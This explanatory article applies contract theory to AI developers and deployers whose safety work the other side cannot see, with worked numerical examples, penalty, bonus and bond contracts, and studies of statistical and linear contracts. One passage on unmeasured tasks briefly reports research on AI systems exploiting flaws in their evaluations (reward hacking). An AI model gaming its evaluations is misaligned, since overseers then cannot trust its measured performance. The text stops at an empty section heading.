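# Trust between AI developers and deployers when safety work cannot be observed

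## The parties, the order of moves and the problem of unseen safety work

Most organisations that use advanced AI models do not build them. A few companies train general-purpose models and sell access to them over the internet, and banks, software firms, travel agencies and public bodies use these models to build services. The *developer* is the company that builds and supplies the model. The *deployer* is the organisation that adapts the model or puts it to use, and is accountable to its own customers. The safety of the finished service depends on work by both, and each does much of that work where the other cannot see it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has models for relationships of this kind. Economists developed most of them before commercial AI existed, to study insurers and policyholders, landlords and tenants, and employers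 and workers.

### Who can see what

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes several competing travel agencies that introduce an AI chatbot for customer relations. When a customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. The agency is the deployer, the company behind the model is the developer, and the customer may be harmed by acting on the advice.

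The chance of such an answer depends partly on the developer's *safety effort*, meaning costly work, such as testing or additional training, that lowers the chance or the size of harm. The developer knows how much it did, but the agency sees only a model that answers questions. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes this imbalance for a single request: the provider observes the whole generation process, while the customer observes only the text and the bill. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) points out that even the choice of model happens inside the provider's systems. Because outputs vary by chance, a client who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether it was bad luck or the provider deliberately cut costs.

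Nobody knows the model's true quality completely, but the developer starts out knowing much more than buyers because it has its own test results and records of earlier failures. Buyers often lack the tools to close this gap. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that large enterprise customers are unsure how to measure, reduce and govern the risks of the AI they adopt.

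The developer, in turn, does not see how thoroughly the agency tested the chatbot on cancellation questions, whether anyone reads the transcripts, or whether the agency has started using the same model for visa advice. Tsoy argues that it is hard to hold the developer responsible because it does not fully control further training and deployment, and therefore assumes, in the basic version of the model, that only the deployers bear the losses from accidents. Yoo and Giannetti (2024), in *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI*, likewise leave part of the responsibility with the buyer, who should follow the design specifications, monitor the outputs and correct what goes wrong.

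The agency's customer sees the least, because the customer cannot observe either company's effort and usually cannot see the contract between them. Tomei and colleagues treat this as a market failure in which companies do not measure the private costs of AI risk and the harm to outsiders has no price.

### Hidden actions and hidden quality

Economists distinguish two problems that arise when a buyer doesn't know what it is buying. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, separates them by when the gap in knowledge arises. In *moral hazard*, both sides know the same things when they sign the contract, but one of them later takes an action that the other cannot observe, and so has an incentive to skimp on it. In *adverse selection*, the seller already knows the quality of what it sells when negotiations begin, and the buyer does not. A developer that promises a round of adversarial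 testing before every update, then quietly drops it in a busy quarter, is a case of moral hazard. If the developer's own tests have already turned up bad legal advice and it sells the model anyway, that is adverse selection. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), a paper on AI agents as hired labour, combines both problems in one model, in which the client observes neither the seller's type (adverse selection) nor the seller's action (moral hazard).

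The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A bonus for good results can change what a developer does next month but not a model that is already finished, although it may affect which developers are willing to sell. Unchecked, adverse selection can leave only low-quality systems in the market. In the experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants over-used AI when bad systems were common.

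In practice, whether unseen safety work is a hidden quality or a hidden action depends on whether it happens before or during the contract. If a developer trains a model in spring and signs up a travel agency in autumn, it made most of its safety choices before the contract existed, so the agency faces a hidden quality. Updates, monitoring and repairs during the contract are hidden actions, and a single purchase usually involves both.

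### Trust as less checking

*Trust* here means relying on the other party without checking, or with less checking, at the risk of loss. This is narrower than the everyday meaning and some scholarly definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's widely used 1995 definition, which UC San Diego's *Trust* page reproduces, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" it. That willingness is a state of mind, which is hard to observe in a company.

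Game theorists, by contrast, often equated trust with cooperation. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object that this confuses an outcome with one of its causes. They instead define trust as checking a partner less often after seeing enough good behaviour, which saves time and money. An outsider can record whether a party checks. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply this definition to AI developers and their users by asking whether users verify a language model's output and whether they look into how regulators audited the system.

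Under this definition, the size of an order is a poor measure of trust. A bank that buys a lot from a developer but tests every release trusts the developer less than a small firm that buys little and tests nothing.

*The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001) notes that economists "solve" problems of trust by giving the other party a reason to behave well, which removes the vulnerability that made it trust in the first place. Defining trust by how much the deployer checks partly avoids this problem, because the definition leaves open why the deployer checks less. The reason may be a good contract, a long acquaintance or carelessness. Some risk of loss must remain, though, for the relationship to involve trust.

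### The order of moves

The usual sequence has five steps.

1. The deployer and the developer agree on a contract, which includes a rule for payment.
2. The developer chooses its safety effort.
3. The deployer adapts the model, runs whatever checks it can, and puts the model to use.
4. An outcome follows: a failure, or a period without one.
5. The deployer pays what the contract requires.

Apart from the third step, this is Rasmusen's standard sequence for hidden actions, with the deployer as the *principal*, who hires, and the developer as the *agent*, who does the work. Chance affects the outcome only after the developer has put in its effort, so neither a failure nor a year without one proves whether the developer was diligent.

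Real dealings depart from this sequence. In textbook models the principal designs the contract, but Artola Velasco and colleagues observe that AI providers set their price lists alone and leave the user with little leverage. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests in safety first and bargains over the fee afterwards. Who writes the contract makes little difference to the basic result. Rasmusen shows that if an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is, bargaining power determines who gets the gains but does not change the best level of effort.

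One can solve such a game by *backward induction*, which starts with the last move. One works out what the party making that move would do, then takes that answer as known when analyzing the move before. Tsoy solves the four-stage travel-agency game this way, working back from the agencies' competition in the market to the developer's investment. The method assumes that each party looks ahead and expects the other to follow its own interest. That is a strong assumption for people, but perhaps a milder one for companies that have lawyers to advise them.

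### A worked example

This example has one developer and one deployer, and all amounts are in millions of dollars a year. Deployment is worth 6 to the deployer before subtracting the cost of any failures. A failure costs the deployer 20. The safety work costs the developer 2 and lowers the chance of a failure in a year from 25% to 5%.

| | With the safety work | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of deployment before failures | 6 | 6 |
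| Average loss from failures | 5% × 20 = 1 | 25% × 20 = 5 |
| Most the deployer would pay | 5 | 1 |
| Developer's cost of the work | 2 | 0 |
| Total gain to both companies | 3 | 1 |

In symbols, let *V* be the value before failures, *L* the loss from a failure, *c* the cost of the work, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the chances of a failure with and without it. The deployer would pay up to *V* − *p*₁*L* for a model with the work and up to *V* − *p*₀*L* for one without. The work is worth doing when it saves more than it costs:

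(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*, or here 0.20 × 20 = 4 > 2.

The *efficient outcome* is the set of choices that would give the two companies the largest total gain if they could observe and enforce everything. In this case, it is therefore to deploy the model and do the safety work.

The totals leave out the travel agency's customer and everyone else outside the contract. Without the safety work, the two companies still share a gain of 1, but the service fails 25% of the time. If each failure also did more than 4 of harm to outsiders, the average harm to them would exceed the companies' gain, and the service would make society poorer even though the companies benefited.

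Now suppose that the contract sets a flat price *P*, that the deployer cannot see the safety work, and that its own checks do not reveal it either. Backward induction starts with the payment, which is *P* whatever happened. At the outcome stage only chance is at work. The deployer's adaptation is the same in both cases, so the first real decision on the way back is the developer's. With the work it earns *P* − 2. Without the work it earns *P*. It would do the work only if

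*P* − 2 ≥ *P*,

and no price satisfies that. A condition of this form, under which a party gains at least as much from doing the promised work as from skipping it, is an *incentive constraint*. Note that *P* drops out. A deployer that pays 5 gets exactly as much safety work as one that pays 1, namely none, and generosity in the fee is wasted.

The companies agree on the contract one step earlier. A deployer that follows this reasoning knows it is buying a model without the safety work, so it will pay no more than 1. If they settle on 0.5, each company gains 0.5. If the developer could have bound itself to do the work, they might have agreed on a price of 3.5, and each would have gained 1.5. Both end up worse off by 1, although neither made a mistake.

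How the loss is divided depends on bargaining. A developer strong enough to charge the most the deployer would pay collects 1 when nobody can see the safety work. If the deployer could rely on the work being done, the developer would collect 5 and keep 3 after paying for the work, so it bears the whole loss of 2. Because honest and dishonest developers get the same low price when the work is unseen, a developer with market power has good reason to want its work checked.

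A deployer that does not think ahead does worse. If it pays 3.5 expecting the developer to do the safety work, it gets a model worth 1 and loses 2.5, while the developer keeps the full 3.5.

If the value of deployment is 4 instead of 6, no trade takes place. With the safety work, the model is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to the deployer, which leaves a total gain of 1 after the developer's cost. Without the work, it is worth 4 − 5 = −1. The deployer foresees that the developer will not do the work, so it declines the model at any price. The gain of 1 is lost, but no unsafe model is deployed, and the customers may well prefer that to the outcome in the first version of the example.

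With these numbers, the situation is familiar from research on trust. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, describes the "trust game" that Kreps introduced in 1990. One player decides whether to trust, and the other decides whether to honour the trust or abuse it. In a single play, the second player gains more by abusing it, so the first player does not trust. *The Trust Paradox* gives payoffs for a closely related game. Each side gets *w* if the second player honours the trust. If the second player exploits it, the first loses *y* and the second gets *w* + *x*. Both get nothing if the first player distrusts and the second would have exploited. The example with a value of 4 and a price of 2.5 has *w* = 0.5, *x* = 2 and *y* = 3.5, where the temptation *x* is the cost of the safety work.

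### How general the result is

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), the classic treatment, traces the problem to actions that one side cannot observe and therefore cannot write into a contract. The agent's satisfaction is *U*(pay) − *V*(effort), where *V* rises with effort. If pay is constant, the agent's choice affects only the second term, so the agent picks the least effort available. In Rasmusen's version, when pay cannot depend on anything, the agent accepts the job and does no work, and the principal, knowing this, offers a wage of zero. In a companion game with the same costs but observable effort, the agent works and the principal nets about 20.

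Bashir and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model built for AI. In it, a developer whose users always adopt its product earns the benefit of adoption, minus the cost of safety if the product is safe or minus a penalty if it is unsafe. If the penalty is zero, the unsafe developer earns more than the safe one by the cost of the safety work.

Having more customers does not give a developer that charges a flat price a reason to do safety work. In Tsoy's model, the developer's safety training benefits every firm that uses its AI model, which makes the work better value for the industry as a whole. But with fifty deployers on flat subscriptions, the developer collects the same fifty fees whether or not it does the work, and still saves 2 by skipping it.

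The result is weakest in how it describes the developer. James reports that people in experiments cooperate more often than the theory predicts, and models an agent who dislikes breaking a promise and keeps it when that dislike outweighs the effort saved. If a developer's managers and engineers put the discomfort of skipping the safety work at more than 2, the developer would do the work for a flat price that covered its costs. Such developers may well exist, but the deployer cannot tell which ones they are. The experiments concern individuals, mostly for small stakes, so they provide little evidence of how a company under pressure to ship behaves. Repeated dealings can also change the calculation, because a developer that skips the work may then lose future business.

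### What would remove the problem

If the deployer could see the safety work and a court would enforce a promise to do it, the problem would disappear. The contract would pay the developer 3.5 for doing the work and nothing otherwise. The developer would do the work, because 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 is more than 0. Holmstrom calls this a forcing contract. It also pays a fixed sum, so the flat price fails only because the developer receives it whether or not it does the work. Yoo and Giannetti find that when the buyer can observe the developer's alignment effort, the best contract for a risk-averse developer pays a fixed reward for the agreed level of effort, because the developer's pay then doesn't depend on uncertain results.

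Even a deployer that can see the safety work may be unable to enforce a contract over it, because a court must be able to judge the work too. Rasmusen gives the example of a client who agrees to pay a barber $50 "if the haircut is especially good" and $10 otherwise. The client can judge the haircut but a court cannot, so the clause is unenforceable. Similarly, a deployer may become convinced, from talks with former staff or from the model's behaviour, that a developer cut corners, but be unable to prove it.

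Some terms pass this test easily. One is uptime, the share of time for which a service is available. Both sides can agree on a figure such as 99.9%, the deployer's servers record every request that gets no reply, and a judge can read the log. The price per unit is on the invoice, though the number of units is harder to verify. Safety effort, however, has no natural unit. Hours and dollars are countable, but a developer can spend plenty of both on tests that were never likely to find anything. A list of named tests is enforceable, but it leaves out harms that nobody thought of. The developer also holds the evidence, and Artola Velasco and colleagues note that providers may refuse to disclose how their models work because competitors could use the information.

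That leaves the outcome, which everybody can see but which is weak evidence in any one year. Suppose that a deployer in the worked example thinks it equally likely that the developer does the work every year or never does it. The chance of a year without a failure is 95% in the first case and 75% in the second, so after one such year the deployer should be about 56% confident that the work is happening. If each year is independent of the last, it takes thirteen years in a row without a failure to reach 95%. A failure is stronger evidence and lowers confidence from 50% to about 17%, but by then the deployer has lost 20. Compliance with an uptime clause, by contrast, can be checked on every request.

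Holmstrom proved that when an agent is risk-averse, a contract can make both sides better off by using any signal, however noisy, that is free to collect and gives information about effort beyond what the payoff reveals.

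## Payment that depends on results

A deployer that cannot see safety work can pay for a result that the work makes more likely, such as a year without failures or a passed test. A developer that skips the work then loses money on average. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agents, describes such a payment as a way to cover the cost of the effort and to limit the agent's risk when good effort ends badly for reasons outside its control. The contract's cost to the deployer depends on what the deployer can measure and whether it can take money back after a failure.

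### Penalties and bonuses

In the worked example, the safety work costs the developer 2 and lowers the chance of a failure from 25% to 5%. Suppose that the contract sets a price *P* and a penalty *F*, which the developer pays after a failure. With the work, the developer expects to earn *P* − 0.05*F* − 2. Without it, the developer expects *P* − 0.25*F*. It does the work if

*P* − 0.05*F* − 2 ≥ *P* − 0.25*F*, which means 0.20 × *F* ≥ 2, or *F* ≥ 10.

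In general, *F* must be at least *c* / (*p*₀ − *p*₁). The price again cancels out, but the penalty now gives the developer a reason to do the safety work. With a penalty of 10, the developer expects to pay 0.5 a year, so it accepts any price of at least 2.5. At a price of 4, each company gains 1.5, the same as if the deployer could watch the work.

A penalty of exactly 10, though, can fail if the estimates are slightly off. If the chance of a failure without the work is really 22%, skipping the work costs the developer 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 in extra penalties and saves it 2. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of optimal contracts, which depend on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities. In simulations of small random problems in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin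 and colleagues, 2026), the principal also had to promise more when the agent misjudged how its actions affected outcomes. A penalty equal to the deployer's whole loss of 20 leaves a wide margin for error. The deployer also doesn't need to know the developer's costs, because the developer then does the work exactly when it is worth doing.

Now suppose the developer cannot pay penalties. *Limited liability* caps what a party can be made to pay, either because of its wealth or because of the law. Contract theorists usually assume a strict version, in which money flows only from the principal to the agent. A start-up without reserves comes close to this. A large developer could easily pay 10 million dollars, but a clause in the contract may protect it from having to.

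The deployer's only option is then to offer a bonus *B* for a year without a failure. The developer does the work if 0.95*B* − 2 ≥ 0.75*B*, so the bonus must also be at least 10. With the safety work, 95% of years pass without a failure, so the deployer expects to pay at least 9.5 a year. The deployment is worth only 5 a year after average losses, so the deployer would lose at least 4.5 a year and does better to buy the model without the safety work.

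Of the 9.5, only 2 covers the cost of the work. The other 7.5 is extra profit, which economists call a *rent*. The developer can demand it because it could skip the work and still collect the bonus in three years out of four. A refundable fee works the same way as a bonus. If the developer charges 3.5 and returns it all after a failure, skipping the work costs it only 0.7 on average, less than the 2 it saves.

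A better measure makes the bonus affordable. Suppose the deployer has a free test that the model passes 95% of the time if the developer did the work and 30% of the time if it did not. The constraint becomes (0.95 − 0.30) × *B* ≥ 2, so a bonus of about 3.1 is enough. The deployer expects to pay 2.9 and keep 2.1, whereas it could gain at most 1 from a model without the work.

### What makes a good measure

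The table compares three results that the deployer could reward with a bonus. It assumes that passing the test and avoiding failures are independent for a given level of safety effort.

| Bonus paid for | Chance with the work | Chance without it | Ratio | Smallest bonus | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure in the year | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Passing the test | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
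| Passing the test and no failure | 90% | 22.5% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The fourth column gives the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely a result is with the work than without it. Dütting and colleagues explain that when an agent has two possible actions and limited liability, the cheapest contract pays only for the result with the highest ratio.

The failure record is a poor measure of effort by itself, but using it alongside the test lowers the expected payment. This is an example of the *informativeness principle*, Holmstrom's result that any signal that adds information about effort is worth using. Holmstrom proved this for risk-averse agents, who dislike pay that varies with luck. In the table, the developer's limited liability gives the deployer a similar reason to want better evidence.

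By the same principle, the contract should leave out any signal that adds no such information. Holmström (2016), in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the example of burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed amount of any loss and the insurer should cover the rest. Similarly, if testing affects whether a chatbot gives bad legal advice but not how expensive the customer's trip was, the developer's penalty should not depend on the price of the trip. The failure rates of other developers' models may belong in the contract, however, because if a new attack defeats every model on the market in the same month, a failure that month reveals little about any one developer.

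Real contracts often ignore such information. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that chief executives' bonuses often don't depend on how other firms in the industry did, so oil executives profit when the oil price rises. Bertrand and Mullainathan, whom the article cites, blame this on poor corporate governance.

Bonuses are an especially expensive way to secure safety work that prevents rare, severe failures, because a year without a failure is only weak evidence that the work was done. A penalty is based on a failure, which is strong evidence that it was not. Suppose failures are fifty times rarer and fifty times more harmful, with a chance of 0.1% with the work and 0.5% without it, and a loss of 1,000. The work is worth just as much as before, but the minimum penalty and the minimum bonus are now both 2 / 0.004 = 500. The deployer would pay the bonus in 99.9%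 of years, whereas the developer would still expect to pay only 0.5 a year in penalties, if it could pay 500 at all.

Mirrlees found a case in which, with no limit on penalties, the principal can get arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome by punishing only extremely bad results, and punishing them more harshly the rarer they are. Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic", and limited liability rules it out.

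### Bonds and fees paid by the developer

A developer can also deposit a bond of 10 with a third party in advance, which it gets back after a year without a failure and otherwise loses. The incentive is the same as with a penalty of 10, and the deployer does not have to sue for the money. But a start-up that could not pay a penalty of 10 cannot post a bond of 10 either, unless someone lends it the money. A bond also ties up capital. If this costs the developer 8% a year, the two companies' joint gain falls from 3 to 2.2.

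A deployer that receives a forfeited bond has a reason to exaggerate failures, or to blame the developer for its own. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how to govern deployed AI agents, the deployer posts the bond, which is "burned" in proportion to verified harm. Burning the bond removes the temptation to make false claims, but would waste an average of 0.5 a year in the worked example. A deployer can achieve something similar by holding back part of the fee until late harms have had time to surface. Holmström finds a compelling case for this in research on executive pay, where accounts hold the money in escrow and adjust it as information arrives.

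The most extreme version hands the developer the entire result. For a user who cannot observe the developer's work on ethical alignment, Yoo and Giannetti propose that the developer keep all the benefits of the deployed system, π, and pay the user a fixed "alignment price", α. The developer's income is then π − α. Because α is the same whatever the developer does, it chooses the level of alignment that maximizes the expected benefits minus its own costs, which is the efficient level. The user charges the highest price that the developer will accept:

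α* = expected benefits − cost of alignment − what the developer could earn elsewhere.

In the worked example, the developer could pay up to 5 − 2 = 3. If the companies agree on 1.5, each expects to gain 1.5. But the developer then earns 4.5 in a good year, before the cost of the work, and loses 15.5 in a bad one.

Yoo and Giannetti prove the result only for a developer that is indifferent to risk, and they acknowledge that real developers may not be fully rational or respond predictably to incentives. Their model also puts no limit on the developer's losses. The contract poses a further problem for ethical alignment in particular, because the developer's reward is the *user's* benefit. If a biased system harms job applicants but saves the employer money, the contract rewards the developer for the savings and doesn't penalize it for the bias unless the bias also hurts the employer.

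### Contracts as statistical tests

The numbers in the table are examples of a general result. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a healthcare provider that wants the most advanced model to summarize its medical notes. Under the usual price per token (a word or part of a word), the developer could send some of the notes to a cheaper model without the deployer noticing. The paper proposes that the deployer instead commit in advance to a payment for each possible quality score. The developer then chooses a model, an automated evaluator scores the text, and the deployer pays the amount set for that score.

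Such a contract works like a statistical test of whether the developer used the good model. The test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive (FP) pays a developer that cut corners, and a false negative (FN) withholds payment from one that did not. Let *b* be the most that the developer could save by cutting corners, and let TP = 1 − FN be the chance that the test recognizes honest work. For a test that pays one fixed bonus when passed,

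smallest bonus = *b* / (1 − FP − FN), and expected payment = *b* / (1 − FP/TP).

For a year without a failure, FP is 75% and FN is 5%, so the largest payment is 10 and the average payment is 9.5. For the test in the worked example, FP is 30% and FN is 5%, so the largest payment is about 3.1 and the average is about 2.9. The main theorem shows that the deployer can find the best contract by finding the best test. This is the test with the lowest FP + FN if the deployer wants to keep the largest payment small, or the lowest FP/TP if it wants to keep the average payment small. The deployer needs only an upper bound on the developer's cost. If it knows only that the safety work costs at most 3, it should raise the bonus for passing the test to 3 / 0.65, or about 4.6.

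Saig and colleagues calculated contracts of this kind designed to make the developer use the largest of three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama model. They used the models' success rates on 974 entry-level programming problems and on 164 harder ones. The bonus had to be larger for the easier problems, because the largest model's lead over the others was smaller on them. Uncertainty about the developer's costs added just under 15% to the bonus in both cases.

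A second experiment used GPT-4's scores, from 1 to 10, for answers to 80 conversational prompts. The contract with the lowest expected payment cost $4.82 per million tokens on average, but it paid only for top scores, up to $12.20. The contract with the lowest maximum payment cost $5.48 on average and paid no more than $6.63. It paid nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for most, and extra for the best. A risk-averse developer might well refuse the first contract and accept the second.

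These are calculations from benchmark scores, and no company worked under the contracts. The researchers note that real prompts are much more varied than the benchmarks. They also assume that evaluation costs nothing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its deployer first makes a cheap, rough check and pays for a thorough one only if the result justifies it. In one case, the cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the thorough check was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4. Under the best contract, the deployer ran the comparison only on short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that won, while long answers earned $0.03 without a comparison. Assuming that a winning answer is worth $2 to the deployer, this contract was worth $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without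 this flexibility.

In theory, the deployer can cut its costs further by inspecting at random. It can always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment if an inspection goes well, so there is no best contract. The researchers consider very large but very unlikely payments impractical and rule them out. One of their remedies is to let an inspection lower the payment but never raise it.

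### A share of the value of the output

An annual bonus has a weakness that the one-year example hides. If a failure happens in February, the bonus is lost, and the developer has no reason to do any more safety work until the next January. Holmström describes the same behaviour in salespeople, who push sales into the next month once they have met this month's target or have no hope of reaching it. A *linear contract*, which pays a fixed share of the value produced, avoids this, because each further unit earns the same amount. In Holmström's version with a risk-averse agent, the best share is

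α = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″),

where *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. The noisier the measure, the smaller the share should be.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, apply a linear contract to a seller with two hidden choices. The seller, who has the developer's role here, secretly picks either a cheap, weak model or an expensive, strong one, and also picks how many tokens to spend on each task. The deployer sees only the quality of the output and pays a share α of its value. Quality rises with the number of tokens *x*, but ever more slowly:

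quality = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)),

where *M* is the best the model can achieve and *k* is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs *c*, the seller spends nothing on a model unless the share exceeds a threshold τ = *c*/(*Mk*). Above the threshold, it spends (1/*k*) × ln(α/τ) tokens. If only one model existed, the best share for the deployer would be √τ: a higher share would buy more quality, but not enough to make up for what the deployer gives away.

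With two models, there is usually a second threshold, θ, at which the seller switches from the weak model to the strong one. Just below θ, a slightly larger share gets the deployer a few more tokens from the weak model, but at θ quality jumps. A deployer that wants the strong model must therefore offer at least θ, even if √τ for that model is lower.

To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson measured how the accuracy of six small open models rose with the number of tokens, using 2,962 mathematics problems and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They set the token prices themselves, mostly so that a switch between models would occur. For two of Meta's Llama models on the mathematics problems, they predicted a switch to the larger model at a share of 37%. Under their fitted values, a deployer content with the smaller model should offer about 14% and would keep value equal to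 about 37 points of accuracy. Offering 37% brings in the larger model and leaves the deployer about 45 points.

A learning algorithm in the seller's role, which was not given the formulas, found the switch at 0.41 after 2,000 rounds. Across the other pairs of models, the learned switching points were mostly within 10–15% of the predictions. A second algorithm, in the deployer's role, learned to offer close to the best share. When large language models took the seller's role, they moved toward the stronger model as the share rose, but used too few tokens.

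In the model, the seller can also pay an up-front fee. The seller then keeps the full value and chooses efficiently, as in Yoo and Giannetti's contract, but limited liability rules the fee out. A fixed cost of checking quality doesn't change the best share, but if the cost is high enough, the contract isn't worth signing. The experiments show that simple learners can find the predicted outcome when every round produces a score on sixteen questions. If a model fails once in twenty years, neither its developer nor the customer gets such feedback.

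*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) criticizes contract models of AI for assuming, without measuring it, that the agent responds to the contract. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measured this in a game where a language model could pay to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Checking was in the model's own interest only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the price of the check. Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra changed their behaviour within 0.03 of the predicted share on average. Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where doing so was against its own interest, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. The incentive constraint therefore predicts some models' behaviour closely and fails for others. It is safer to assume that the companies that build the models respond to incentives,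 since *Teaming Up with AI* points out that AI providers are typically businesses maximizing profit.

### Safety work that no test covers

Every contract discussed so far pays for what the deployer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, raise the classic objection that when an agent has several tasks, rewarding one draws time and attention away from the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may work harder on the basic skills in the test, but at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

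In their model, an agent divides its effort between a measurable task and an unmeasurable one. If the measure is free of noise, the best reward per unit of the measurable task is

α₁ = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. *C*₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasurable task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks compete for the same engineers, *C*₁₂ is positive and the reward should be below the full value of the measured work. The right reward can even be zero for a task that the principal can measure perfectly. If the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher.

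Suppose that only half of the safety work in the worked example affects the test. The other half is a search for harms that nobody has listed, and each half costs 1. A developer that does only the first half still passes the test 95% of the time, so it collects the same bonus and saves 1, but the chance of a failure rises from 5% to 15%. The deployment is now worth 3, and paying an average bonus of 2.9 leaves the deployer with almost nothing. If the engineers had been doing some searching for unlisted harms out of professional pride, the bonus gives their managers a reason to move them off it.

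Holmström cites the bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties. He also cites BP, where pressure for measurable results in oil exploration probably contributed to the spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because small delays in maintaining backup systems seemed to carry little risk. AI researchers have applied the same theory to AI systems themselves. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, warns that training a system only on what can be measured may make it worse at what can't. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on the same work to explain why AI systems exploit flaws in their evaluations.

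The simplest response is to weaken the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best, even for an agent indifferent to risk, when the unmeasurable task is essential and draws on the same effort as the measurable one. The proof assumes that the agent does some work without being rewarded for it. That may be true of a builder or a teacher who takes pride in the job. The developer in the worked example does no safety work for a flat price, so weakening its reward would achieve nothing. How much a weaker reward helps a deployer therefore depends on how much safety work its developer would do anyway.

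Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, so that one agent does the easily measured work for high rewards and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A deployer could pay its developer by test results and hire an outside team, at a fixed fee, to look for unlisted harms. Restricting the agent can also substitute for rewarding it. For example, a contract could forbid the developer to train on the test questions. But Holmström observes that firms can control their employees' work through job design and rules in ways that are hard to copy in a contract between separate companies.

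The deployer can also go back to basing payment on failures, the broadest measure it has. A failure counts against the developer whether the harm that caused it was listed or not. In the example with two halves, the search for unlisted harms costs 1 and lowers the chance of a failure by ten percentage points, so a penalty of 1 / 0.10 = 10 is again enough to make it worthwhile. A bonus for a year without a failure would also have to be 10, which the deployer could not afford. If the developer has limited liability, the deployer must therefore choose between a test that is precise but narrow and a failure record that covers all harms but costs too much to reward.

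## Safety investment when the developer moves first

In the contracts discussed so far, the developer did all the safety work and the deployer paid for it. Real products usually need safety work from both. Benjamin Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software to summarize doctors' notes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). The model developer trains the model, tests it and adds general safeguards. The software company then adapts the model and adds clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. Because the developer moves first, it can predict how much safety work the deployer will do if the developer leaves some undone.

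Two game-theoretic models of this sequence give different results for minimum safety standards. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) found that a weak standard for deployers alone can make products less safe. Tsoy, using the model with competing travel agencies, found that minimum standards do not reduce safety investment as long as the companies stay in the market. In both models the deployer can see the developer's work, so the problems they describe would exist even if nothing were hidden.

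### Shared revenue and two rounds of work

In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies first agree that the developer will get a share δ of the revenue and the deployer the rest. The developer then raises the technology's safety from zero to a level *s*₀, and the deployer raises it further to *s*₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × *s*₁. The companies' gains are

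developer: δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

deployer: (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the last.

Backward induction starts with the deployer. A little more safety earns it (1 − δ)*r* and costs it 2*c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀), so it keeps adding safety until the two are equal:

*s*₁ − *s*₀ = (1 − δ)*r* / 2*c*₁.

The developer's safety level does not appear on the right-hand side, so the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever level the developer chose. Knowing this, the developer weighs only its own cost against its share of the revenue and chooses *s*₀ = δ*r* / 2*c*₀.

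If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally, the developer invests 0.25, the deployer adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company gains 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875. In the efficient outcome, each would invest 0.5, and their total gain would be 0.5 instead of 0.375. Each company invests only half the efficient amount because it pays the full cost of its own work but gets half of the revenue that the work brings in.

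Changing the revenue split doesn't increase safety. With 80% of the revenue, the developer would invest 0.4 and the deployer would add 0.1, so safety would still be 0.5.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

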